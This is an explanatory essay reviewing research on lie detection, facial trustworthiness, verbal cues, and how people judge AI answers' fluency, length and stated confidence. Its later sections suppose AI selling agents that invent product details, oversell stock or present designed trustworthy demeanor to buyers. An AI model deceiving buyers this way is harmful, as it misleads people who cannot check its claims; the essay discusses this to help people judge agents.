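Choosing a voucher with relevant experience, such as a former detective, may not help a buyer. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which professionals and other people judged the same statements, and the professionals did no better. They included police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. Across the whole literature, professionals averaged 54.5% accuracy, against 53.3% for nonprofessionals, and most of this gap disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. Professionals were more skeptical, calling 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for nonprofessionals.

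A few individuals might still be exceptional. In *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), Gary Bond (not the Charles Bond of the meta-analysis) tested students and law enforcement personnel on videotaped statements by paroled felons, and found two correctional officers who were over 80% accurate in their first assessment. But when researchers test many people, some will do very well by luck. On a test of 20 statements, about six in every 1,000 people who guess by coin flip will get at least 16 right. Even if a few real experts exist, the dental practice would need many test results to know that its voucher was one of them.

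A voucher's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* (Curci, Lanciano and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which the correlation between confidence and accuracy was just 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the paper's own experiment, 50 judges each watched ten interviews. Greater confidence went with higher accuracy when the interviewee was telling the truth, but with lower accuracy when the interviewee was lying. This pattern would appear if people feel surest when they believe someone, whether or not they are right. People also tend to report that they can detect lies, although as a group they do no better than guessing. *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities* (Fernandes, Jonauskaite and colleagues, 2023) calls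 this a paradox. A voucher who is certain the owner was telling the truth therefore provides hardly better evidence than one who only thinks so, unless the certainty comes from something other than the conversation.

Training improves people's accuracy a little. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with an untrained group, and found an average improvement of 0.331 standard deviations. On a test of 16 statements, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 12.5 percentage points, so this is roughly a four-point improvement, perhaps from 54% to 58%. Trainees got better at recognizing lies (0.422) but hardly any better at recognizing truths (0.060). Guiding people toward signs of truthfulness improved their accuracy only on truths.

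Teaching people to examine what a sender says improved lie detection more than teaching them to watch how the sender behaves, which had only small effects. One commercial approach is to train people to notice micro-expressions, very brief facial movements that supposedly reveal hidden emotions. Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to this training, a bogus course or no course in *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, and those who got the real training did no better at detecting lies.

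### Who is lying matters more than who is judging

Some senders (the people telling lies or truths) are easy to read and others fool almost everyone, but judges differ little in accuracy. Levine et al. (2022) cite an estimate that detectability varies about seven times as much between senders as accuracy does between judges. They also analyzed an unusually large experiment in which 50 people acted as both senders and judges. Each person answered eight questions on topics such as a favorite vacation destination, lied in four of the answers, and judged nearly everyone else's answers, which produced 19,348 usable judgments. Average accuracy was 55%, with a standard deviation of 3 points across judges and 8 points across senders.

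Another test for skill is whether judges who do well on some statements also do well on others. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, cite a second meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which judges' accuracy had a consistency score of 0.13. Researchers usually want about 0.70. The score for how easily people could read a given sender was 0.67. To check whether understanding the words was masking differences in people's ability to read behavior, Law and colleagues had English-speaking students judge people speaking German. They found no differences in skill among these students or among German-speaking judges.

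Levine attributes the slightly above-chance average to a small share of people who are terrible liars. If judges were always right about 8 senders in every 100 and guessed about the other 92, they would get 8 plus 46, or 54, right. This simplified calculation leaves out truth bias, but it fits the evidence that accuracy depends mostly on the sender. If it is right, the 54% average combines a few easy cases with many in which judges are only guessing, and competent swindlers would be in the second group.

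This means that choosing a better voucher, or asking several, may not fix the problem. If five people have each talked with the same persuasive owner, they may all make the same mistake. Their agreement would then be better evidence that the owner is persuasive than that the owner is honest.

### Are laboratory lies too trivial?

Many researchers and practitioners object that these experiments have little to do with serious deception, because a student who lies about a vacation has no reason to feel guilty or afraid. According to the leakage hypothesis, high stakes produce strong emotions that liars cannot fully hide, so important lies should be easier to detect. *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016) takes the most optimistic position, arguing that people can and do detect lies accurately. It predicts that this ability will appear in nonconscious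 reactions, when missing a lie would be dangerous, and when calling someone a liar carries little risk.

Some evidence suggests that lies are easier to detect when the stakes are higher. Bond and DePaulo found 20 studies that varied how much senders wanted to be believed, and lies by the more motivated senders were slightly easier to detect (d = 0.17). But when Bond and DePaulo compared studies with and without motivated senders, accuracy was almost the same, at 53.9% and 53.4%. Judges also believed motivated senders less often, whether or not they were lying. An honest owner who badly needs the $4,000 sale may look as nervous as a dishonest one.

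Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, tested the leakage hypothesis without human judges. They collected 144 samples in which researchers had used a statistical formula to predict lies from several features of the senders' behavior at once. Accuracy was nearly 70% and stable across settings, whereas the hypothesis that high stakes make lies leak out predicts higher accuracy for motivated or emotional senders. The formulas clearly did better than human judges, who are right 54% of the time, so behavior contains some information about lying. But researchers fit such formulas to a whole set of statements afterwards, while a judge has to decide about one sender in the moment. People seem to do so badly mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave much alike.

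The evidence that people detect lies nonconsciously is weak too. Levine discusses two experiments in which indirect measures beat people's explicit judgments. The indirect measures had effects of 0.32 and 0.27, both smaller than the usual 0.41 for explicit judgments. They did better because the explicit judgments in those two experiments were unusually poor (−0.23 and −0.01). Other researchers have had mixed results when trying to replicate such findings.

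Critics are also right that many laboratory liars have no time to prepare, but preparation helps the liar, and a dishonest seller has usually told the same story to many customers. Bond and DePaulo found that judges were less accurate when senders had planned what to say. In *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (Cash, Dianiska and Lane, 2019), speakers described or denied simple actions such as bouncing a ball, and rehearsed some of the statements three times. Judges were worse at telling true descriptions from false ones when the speakers had practiced them, and believed practiced descriptions more often whether they were true or false.

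A better objection is that the judges in these experiments have nothing to check. In ordinary life, people usually discover a lie days or months later, from a document, a confession or another person, and seldom by watching someone tell it. Bond and DePaulo accept this criticism of their own field, and Levine reports more than two dozen newer experiments in which people did much better using methods other than watching the sender's behavior. An arbiter with the courier's photographs of the cracked tablets has evidence to check, unlike the judges in the standard experiment.

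### Statements and character

The 54% figure measures how often people correctly classify a single short statement by a stranger when half of the statements are lies and there is no outside evidence. The arbiter who has only two conflicting accounts is close to this situation. The figure shouldn't be assumed to apply to a voucher who has bought from a seller a dozen times, because that person can also draw on those purchases.

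The figure is also weak evidence of how well people judge character. Researchers tell senders when to lie, which makes the test fair but means that whether senders lie doesn't depend on how honest they usually are. Outside the laboratory, some people lie far more than others, and Bond and DePaulo suggest that judges may be able to notice these differences.

Even perfect lie detection would not be enough to predict what an agent will do. The owner whose selling agent relied on an outdated stock list was honest but mistaken. A voucher who could detect every lie would have found that owner truthful, and the dental practice would still have paid for tablets it wasn't going to get.

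## Faces, voices and manner as signs of honesty

A voucher who meets the selling agent's owner gets more than a transcript. The voucher can notice whether the owner looks away, how steadily the owner speaks, and how long the answers are. Each of these is a cue, an observable feature from which people infer honesty. A cue is diagnostic if it differs between liars and people who tell the truth. Demeanor is the impression of honesty that someone's face, voice and manner give, apart from what they say. Some vouchers will meet only an agent, which may also have a face and a voice.

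### The lens model

Nobody can observe honesty directly, so people infer it from cues. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik in 1952, describes this process. A hidden trait, such as the owner's honesty, affects cues that the voucher can observe, such as a steady voice or a detailed answer. The voucher then combines the cues into an impression. That impression can be wrong because the cues have little to do with honesty or because the voucher relies on the wrong ones.

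Researchers often write the model as a product, leaving aside a term for whatever a simple combination of cues misses:

accuracy = strength of the cues × match × consistency

Accuracy is the correlation between the judge's impressions and people's actual honesty. Strength is how well the best combination of cues would predict honesty. Match is how closely the judge's way of combining cues agrees with the best one, and consistency is how faithfully the judge sticks to it. If strength, match and consistency were 0.3, 0.9 and 0.7 (invented numbers), multiplying them would give an accuracy of about 0.19. Teaching the judge to combine the cues in the best way would raise accuracy only to 0.21, while doubling the strength of the cues would raise it to about 0.38.

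### Wrong cues or weak ones?

People are poor at detecting lies (54% correct), and a popular explanation is that they look for the wrong things. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) reports a worldwide survey which found that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. The belief about eye contact is wrong, since liars and truth-tellers differed in eye contact by only 0.01 standard deviations across 32 studies.

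Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, argue that false beliefs about cues to deception impair people's judgment when they become distrustful and think hard about what they see. In their first experiment, 93 students watched eight videos of people who denied stealing $100. Half of the denials were true. The researchers had some students narrow their eyes as they watched, to induce distrust, and had others open them wide. The distrustful students rated the truth-tellers as more deceptive than the liars. In a second experiment, the researchers found the same effect and asked students for their reasons. Greater reliance on false beliefs about cues explained part of the effect.

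Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, doubts this explanation. Judges who rely on a useless cue are only guessing, so they should be right 50% of the time. To do much worse, they would need a cue that reliably points the wrong way or a very unusual set of liars. Stel and van Dijk, in *Response*, answer that one of the false beliefs does point the wrong way, because people think liars move their hands more when they move them less. But the evidence on hand movements is contradictory. One meta-analysis found a difference of 0.38 standard deviations based on five studies, and an earlier one found 0.00 based on 29.

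*Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (Lob, Chakir and colleagues, 2024) supports Levine on this point. The researchers told some participants to judge videos only by how much the speaker looked away. These participants got 52% right when liars and truth-tellers looked away equally often, but only 19% when the researchers picked videos in which the truth-tellers looked away and the liars didn't. So relying on gaze is usually no better than chance, and is much worse than chance only with unusual speakers.

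The rival explanation is that people mostly use the right cues, but the cues are weak. Hartwig and Bond tested both accounts in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses built on the lens model. In the first, they measured how 66 cues correlated with being judged a liar, using 153 samples. Eye contact correlated only weakly (−0.15), despite what people say in surveys. Seeming incompetent (0.59) and seeming ambivalent (0.49) correlated far more strongly. Hartwig and Bond also found that the cues that make people look deceptive closely match the cues that liars show, with a correlation of 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another. In the last analysis, the match between the judges' use of cues and the best use was very strong.

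The evidence favors weak cues, rather than wrong beliefs about liars, as the main reason people judge honesty poorly. People do hold wrong beliefs, but these have limited influence on their intuitive judgments, and correct beliefs don't help much either. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) asked 246 people about 17 features of what liars say, such as contradictions and spontaneous corrections. On average, participants were right about fewer than six. Those who knew more rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but they rated lies about the same as other participants did (0.01).

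The table shows how weak the cues are. The effect sizes come from a 2003 meta-analysis that Levine summarizes. The last column converts each effect size, under the usual statistical assumptions, into how often the cue would identify the lie when one truth and one lie are chosen at random.

| Cue | Studies | Difference between lies and truths (standard deviations) | Picks out the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
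| Fewer details | 24 | 0.30 | 58% |
| Sounding uncertain | 10 | 0.30 | 58% |
| Seeming nervous | 16 | 0.27 | 58% |
| Higher-pitched voice | 21 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Fidgeting | 14 | 0.16 | 55% |
| Eye contact | 32 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 | 50% |

### Cues that change from person to person

Even these figures may overstate how useful the cues are, because effects tend to shrink as researchers collect more data. In a 1981 meta-analysis, voice pitch had an effect of 2.26, which would make it an excellent lie detector. By 2003 the figure was 0.21. The effect for dilated pupils fell from 1.49 to 0.39 over the same period.

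Levine found one likely reason when a training experiment went wrong. One group of judges learned four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, a second group learned four useless cues, and a third got no training. The first group did worst. The test videos showed only two people, and when the researchers coded the videos, they found that three of the four cues linked to lying were slightly more common when these two told the truth, although most people show them slightly more when they lie. The two people also differed from each other far more than either one's lies differed from their truths.

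This helps explain the statistical formulas that Hartwig and Bond found could classify nearly 70% of statements correctly. In each study, most of the predictive power came from a single cue, but the cue differed from study to study. Levine thinks the formulas are overfitted, meaning that they fit chance features of one set of speakers and would do much worse on new ones. A voucher who meets the refurbishing firm's owner for the first time is also judging a new speaker. The voucher can notice that the owner's voice is high-pitched but can't tell whether it is higher than usual for this owner, or what it means if it is.

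Levine describes the same problem outside the laboratory, in a trial at international airports. Some security agents learned to look for suspicious behavior, and others learned to question passengers and examine their answers. Agents who looked for suspicious behavior caught 3% of the mock passengers whom the researchers sent through with something to hide, while those who questioned passengers caught two-thirds.

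### Judges who are wrong together

Someone who makes eye contact usually also speaks fluently and sits still, and observers respond to the combination of cues rather than to any one of them. Levine calls people "matched" if they look honest when they tell the truth or shifty when they lie. A sizable group are "mismatched", meaning that they are smooth liars or socially awkward people who are telling the truth. Observers tend to make the same wrong judgment about mismatched people.

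Lob and colleagues give the example of Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos. She was known for never breaking eye contact, and for years patients, journalists and investors believed in a test that did not work. A court later convicted her of fraud.

*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, a larger analysis of more than 45,000 judgments, separated the effect of the speaker from that of the particular statement. Differences in how easily people could classify the statements explained 21% of the variation. Speakers did not differ in this way, and differences between judges explained less than 0.01%. This seems at first to contradict the previous section's finding that some people are much easier to read than others.

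It still fits the idea of mismatched demeanor quite well. Imagine that people believe a charming owner 75% of the time, whether or not the owner is lying. They will be right about 75% of the owner's truths and 25% of the lies. If they believe an awkward owner only 40% of the time, they will be right about 40% of the truths and 60% of the lies. With equal numbers of truths and lies, they will be right about each owner 50% of the time, so neither is easier to judge overall. But they will usually judge the charming owner correctly when the owner is honest and miss most of the lies. Earlier experiments that used only a few statements from each speaker may have mistaken differences between statements for differences between speakers.

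Either way, if the dental practice's owner is charming, the person vouching was always likely to form a good impression, and that impression would have been nearly as good if the tablets did not exist.

### Reading strangers when money is at stake

Most lie-detection experiments tell people when to lie. Economists have instead built games in which people lie because it pays, which is closer to what somebody selling tablets faces. *How private is private information?* (Belot and van de Ven, 2016) reports a game in which 310 students in Amsterdam played buyers and sellers. Each seller secretly drew a red or a black card. The seller earned €20 if the buyer chose red, whatever the card was, while the buyer earned €20 only by naming the card's true color. Sellers had ten seconds face to face with a buyer to recommend a color. Nearly all the sellers with a red card recommended red, and so did about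 89% of those with a black card.

Belot and van de Ven measured the buyers' skill with a simple difference:

D = share of buyers who choose red when the card is red − share who choose red when it is black

D is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, like the gap between a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Across the four versions of the game, D ranged from 0.11 to 0.18. Some of this detection was easy, since a seller who recommends black has no reason to lie. Among sellers who recommended red, D was between 0.09 and 0.14. Overall, 62% of buyers followed an honest red recommendation and 50% followed a dishonest one. This 12-point gap is slightly larger than the 8-point gap in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of lie detection, and it corresponds to 56% accuracy when the two kinds of card are equally common.

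An edge of this size matters more to a market than to a single buyer. Sellers with a good product could expect to earn 24% more than sellers with a bad one, so even poor judges of character reward good products a little. But half of the buyers followed a dishonest recommendation and lost everything.

In two versions of the game, buyers had another 90 seconds to question the seller. They did no better, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement. The same buyers also didn't consistently do well. A buyer's score in one half of the session was almost unrelated to their score in the other half (a correlation of 0.02), whereas sellers were somewhat consistent in how well they persuaded people (0.24).

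When buyers were especially confident, the gap widened from 12 points to 19, which does favor vouchers. This conflicts with the lie-detection studies in which confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. These buyers may have noticed something real or asked a question that unsettled the seller, but the experiment can't distinguish between such explanations.

An earlier study by Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven used a television game show in which two contestants talked and then each chose whether to cooperate or betray the other for a large prize. As Belot and van de Ven summarize it, observers predicted the decisions somewhat better than chance. Observers could to some extent tell sincere promises from false ones when the host had asked the contestant directly whether they would cooperate, but not when the contestant volunteered the promise. A voucher might therefore learn slightly more from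 asking the owner "Are these twenty tablets in your stockroom now?" than from listening to a sales pitch. Asking questions didn't help in the card game, however, which is a reason not to expect much from this.

### Trustworthy-looking faces

People form an impression of someone's trustworthiness from a photograph almost immediately, and that impression affects what they do. Sutherland and Young (2022) note that how trustworthy a face looks can predict consumers' choices and who gets a loan online. Marini, Paglieri and colleagues (2022) found in *Facial impression of trustworthiness biases statement credibility unless suppressed by facemask* that a trustworthy-looking face makes a statement seem more credible.

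The best summary of how accurate these impressions are is *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* by Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), who combined the existing studies in two meta-analyses. How trustworthy a face looked had a correlation of 0.14 with how trustworthy the person was, which accounts for about 2% of the differences between people. For the accuracy of individual judges, the figure was 0.27. Judgments were more accurate for aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than for honesty or returning money, the two that matter to a buyer of tablets. Foo and colleagues conclude that the accuracy is real but unlikely to be of practical use.

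The true figure for money may be lower still. Several earlier experiments had put people's accuracy at about 55%, but many of them used the same photographs, and some chose the faces that people had judged most accurately before. In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) used new faces and real money. Players could send 10 Swiss francs to a stranger, the experimenters tripled the money, and the stranger chose how much of it to return. The 131 players saw only the strangers' photographs, and they were no more likely to send money to people who returned it. In a second study, 266 students were paid for correct predictions and also did no better than chance. With 31 faces, the first study could easily have missed a correlation as small as 0.14, so the two papers don't really conflict.

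People mostly share the same reactions to faces. If each player had reacted in their own way, pooling their opinions would have cancelled out some errors, and they might have done better. Rule et al. (2013) found no relationship between ratings of students' faces and whether the students had cheated, even though the raters agreed with one another.

### Does more detail mean more honesty?

What people say is more informative than how they look while saying it, and the amount of detail is the strongest verbal cue. Liars tend to give less detail because they have to invent it and each invention risks exposing them, while someone who lived through an event can draw on a memory of it. Yet in the survey by Bogaard and colleagues, only 35% of participants thought liars give less detail, and 37% thought they give more.

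Lob and colleagues tested whether people get better at telling true statements from false ones if they judge only by detail. The statements came from students who had either looked for a place on campus or stolen a copy of an exam, and who all claimed to be innocent. Judges rated each statement's detail from 0 to 10 and had to call it true if they gave it 6 or more. In the first study, they got 61% right, compared with 53% for people who judged however they liked. Watching a video instead of reading a transcript made no clear difference.

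The next two studies added the misleading videos in which honest people looked away and liars held the interviewer's gaze. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| | Judged by detail | Judged freely |
|---|---|---|
| Second study, ordinary videos | 84% | 57% |
| Second study, misleading videos | 60% | 57% |
| Third study, misleading videos | 68% | 39% |

In the third study, judges who used detail got 79% right on the ordinary videos, 11 points more than on the misleading ones. Lob and colleagues attribute the drop to gaze, which people seem to find hard to ignore even when told to. But the original interviewers had also rated truths only 2 points higher than lies for detail in the misleading set, compared with 4 points in the ordinary set. This smaller difference could explain some of the drop.

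The figures of 79% and 84% are far higher than a cue with an average effect of 0.30 could produce. Stories about where someone was and what they did can include a lot of detail, and these interviews encouraged people to talk. In the second study's ordinary set, truthful statements averaged 694 words and lies averaged 262. A seller's statement that "the tablets are in good condition" gives far less detail to judge.

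The same rule appeared to fail in *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, where 217 Arabic speakers each watched one interview about a damaged laptop. The truthful man gave 41 details about the incident and the liar gave 17, so the rule should have worked. The paper reports that 23% of observers who used the rule caught the liar, compared with 43% of those who judged freely.

However, judging by the paper's own counts, the 23% is probably the share of observers using the rule who said "lie" about *either* interview. It comes from 26 observers, and the 43% comes from 48. Together they make 74, the number of observers in the entire experiment who judged that either man was lying. Of these, 51 caught the liar and the other 23 wrongly disbelieved the truthful man. If this reading is right, the rule made people more trusting, but the published counts don't show how many of those using it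 caught the liar.

The likely cause is the researchers' cutoff. Observers were supposed to call an account false if they rated its detail at 5 or below, but the liar's average rating was 5.96. With no other interview for comparison, 17 details must have seemed like a fair number. The result also comes from only one liar and one honest man. Still, a voucher who talks with one owner has the same difficulty, because nobody can say how much detail is enough.

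Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022), in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, raise two further objections. An interviewer can't count details during a conversation, though a rough estimate may do. More seriously, a liar who learns about the rule can add details. They recommend looking at the kind of detail people give. Truthful accounts contain more complications, such as a friend who was waiting at the wrong entrance, and more checkable sources, such as a named witness. In one experiment, liars who had learned about complications still reported fewer of them than truth-tellers did. Telling people that the interviewer wanted details to check widened the gap, because honest people had more of them to add.

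Much of this evidence comes from Vrij's own research group. But checkable sources are useful even if no theory of lying is right. If the owner gives the tablets' serial numbers and the courier's name, the voucher can call the courier instead of trying to judge whether the owner seems honest.

### When somebody designs the demeanor

Suppose the voucher never meets the owner but has a video call with the selling agent, which appears as a friendly middle-aged woman with a calm voice. The lens model still describes how the voucher forms an impression. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) applies the same kind of model to AI systems and argues that people's accuracy depends partly on whether a system offers relevant cues and partly on whether people notice those cues and use them well.

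The link between these cues and honesty is different for an AI agent, though. Human liars are supposed to give themselves away through emotion or mental effort that they can't hide, but the agent's maker chose its face and voice before the conversation began. When the agent sells the same twenty tablets twice, its voice stays as calm as it was the first time, unless somebody designed it to change. In the earlier formula, the strength of the cues can therefore be zero, in which case a more skilled judge does no better.

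It is easy to make a face look more trustworthy. In one version of their game, Jaeger and colleagues shifted the shape of real faces 30% of the way toward a computer-generated prototype. The changes were subtle, and the photographs still looked realistic. People also seem to respond to artificial faces much as they do to real ones. Robbins and Grigoryeva (2024), in *The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust*, showed 5,001 US adults randomly assigned sets of human and AI-generated faces and asked how far they would trust each person. The questionnaire worked almost equally well with every set. The study tested a survey method, so it doesn't show whether a well-designed face wins more trust in a sale, but it gives no sign that people set aside their usual reactions when a face is synthetic.

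Jaeger and colleagues also mention an argument against relying on faces at all. If some facial feature did mark trustworthy people, selfish people who had it would benefit from the trust, and the feature would stop being informative. This is slow among humans, who can't easily change their faces, but it could be much faster among AI agents, because a seller of tablets can change an agent's face in an afternoon.

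A trustworthy manner could even become a bad sign. The invented market has 160 trustworthy and 40 untrustworthy agents. If 60% of the trustworthy agents have a carefully designed friendly face, but 90% of the untrustworthy ones do because their makers have more to gain from it, then 96 trustworthy and 36 untrustworthy agents look friendly. Only 73% of the friendly-looking agents would be trustworthy, compared with 80% of the whole market. Nobody knows whether real markets work like this, and the voucher on the video call can't find out by studying the face more closely.

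When people judge many human strangers, their mistakes in trusting charming liars and doubting awkward truth-tellers partly cancel out. But one company can give the same face and voice to an agent that talks with thousands of buyers. If that demeanor makes the agent seem more or less honest than it is, all of the buyers are likely to err in the same direction.

Detail also loses much of its value as a sign of honesty. A human liar has to invent the scratch on the third tablet and remember it later. An agent can describe twenty scratches on twenty tablets, whether or not anyone has inspected them, and repeat the list without mistakes. This is the countermeasure Vrij and colleagues worry about, but it takes an agent almost no effort. Checkable details remain more useful, because an agent can make up a serial number but can't make the manufacturer confirm it.

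A maker could also build in a reliable cue. The refurbishing firm might program its agent to sound hesitant, or to show a warning, whenever its stock figures are more than an hour old. There would then have been a visible sign of trouble with the twice-sold tablets. But a swindler's agent can always sound confident, and an honest maker's warning can break unnoticed. To learn whether the agent's confidence is a reliable sign, someone would have to compare it with the stockroom records over many sales, which a voucher can't do in a ten-minute call.

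## Fluency, confidence and length in AI text

Many people who vouch or approve will never see an agent's face or hear its voice. They will only read what it writes, which will usually be clear, confident and as detailed as they like. People tend to take fluency, or how easily they can read and understand a text, as a sign that the text is true.

This is often sensible among people. Suppose the dental practice phones a refurbishing firm and asks a clerk about the tablets' batteries. A clerk who has tested them can easily say that eighteen last a full day and two need replacing, but one who hasn't would have to invent those details, and most would hesitate or offer to find out. Suppose 80% of clerks who have tested the batteries give a clear, detailed answer, compared with 20% of those who haven't. If half of all clerks have tested them, a clear answer raises the chance that this clerk has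 from 50% to 80%.

That inference fails when the writer can answer clearly without knowing the subject. If a selling agent describes the batteries clearly 99% of the time whether or not anyone has tested them, a clear description leaves the chance at 50%. The buyer may still feel as reassured as after talking to the clerk.

Polished text could do harm by raising people's trust in everything an agent writes, or by weakening their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. An experiment that measures only how much people trust an agent can't show whether their discrimination changed.

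### Repetition and the feeling of truth

The oldest evidence that people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to take in comes from experiments on repetition. People rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and the usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

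Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants to estimate how much repetition makes a statement seem truer. Small studies tend to report larger effects, partly because journals prefer striking results. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). On the usual statistical assumptions, a repeated statement would seem truer than a new one about 60% of the time.

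The effect varied a lot between studies, depending on factors such as the type of statement, how long people first saw it, and whether anything marked it as true or false. It is only indirect evidence about polished writing, because familiarity makes a repeated statement easy to read even if it is badly written. But an agent can repeat a claim effortlessly. If the selling agent writes "tested and in stock" in its listing, its messages and its invoice, the voucher has read the claim three times but still has only one source for it.

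### Longer explanations

The best evidence on length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 301 people questions with an AI model's answer and explanation. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects. For each of 40 questions, participants estimated the probability that the AI was right. The researchers could compare these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which participants never saw.

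When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, they were more confident in the right one 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The participants' rate is close to the 57% that Bond and DePaulo's lie-detection data imply for telling truths from lies. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate the AI's accuracy.

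In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the AI was. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but discrimination stayed near guessing. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, and the statistical analysis favored no real difference.

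Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. In the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the AI 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. A manager who approves an agent's purchases similarly has little knowledge of the seller's stockroom.

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and explanations don't always have this effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people. Their confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, 5.78 with one kind of explanation and 5.70 with another. They were more confident when the AI was more certain. A literature review in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made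 people rely on AI more without improving their decisions. Citations can also raise trust even when they only weakly support the answer, although people who can open the sources may catch more wrong answers.

### Confident wording

People also respond to how sure an AI sounds. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong; one recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave doses of the drug about five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%", which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

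Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence sign, answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low confidence averaged 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The meaningless sign therefore shifted ratings as much as an answer's correctness did, though both effects were small. The sign did not significantly change how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

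Once participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust depended heavily on its correctness and no longer on the type of indicator. However, each participant learned about only one answer. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who understood "confidence" in several different ways. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

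If confident wording mostly changes how much people trust an agent overall, an agent that expresses doubt when it is more likely to be wrong might help people judge which of its answers are right. Steyvers and colleagues found some support for this. When they kept only the judgments in which the AI's wording matched its internal confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate.

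*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested what happens when an AI expresses doubt in the wrong places. In its puzzle task, a person tells an AI which piece to place but can't see the board. In the study, 210 people watched recordings of such conversations and said how they would respond to the AI's latest message. Each participant saw one version of the messages. Only 36% of the moves were right.

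| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece it had placed | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, plus doubt on moves the researchers knew were wrong | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, plus doubt on moves where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

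With the original messages, people accepted nearly four out of five moves and couldn't tell which were wrong. When the researchers added doubt to the messages for about half of the wrong moves, people got much better at telling right moves from wrong ones, even though they still couldn't see the board. But the researchers knew which moves were wrong, and real agents don't have anyone to tell them that. When the AI's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its errors, determined where the doubt went, people became more suspicious of right and wrong moves alike and did worse than with the description alone.

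The description helped because participants could compare it with their request. It was also true, since the researchers had written it to match the piece the AI placed. But a seller can write a description that matches the order even when the tablets don't exist.

Two papers give further reason to doubt that agents can hedge in the right places. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states its finding in its title. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends against treating confident wording as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the specific task. Validating the selling agent's wording would again require comparing its claims with the stockroom records.

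*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which advice from an AI nearly doubled people's confidence and made them much less willing to leave a question unanswered, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. An arbiter who reads an agent's account of a dispute may therefore feel ready to rule on it even when nobody knows who is right.

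### What a warning can do

A simple remedy is to warn people that AI can be wrong. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings in an experiment on health advice. Of the 500 participants, 116 saw only the usual one-line disclaimer. The other 384 first went through cards that explained particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer and what was wrong with it. Some of them also read how language models produce such errors. All participants then saw the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

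The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. But people's confidence in deciding when to rely on AI did not differ significantly (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them). Many participants wrote that they would be more careful and check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

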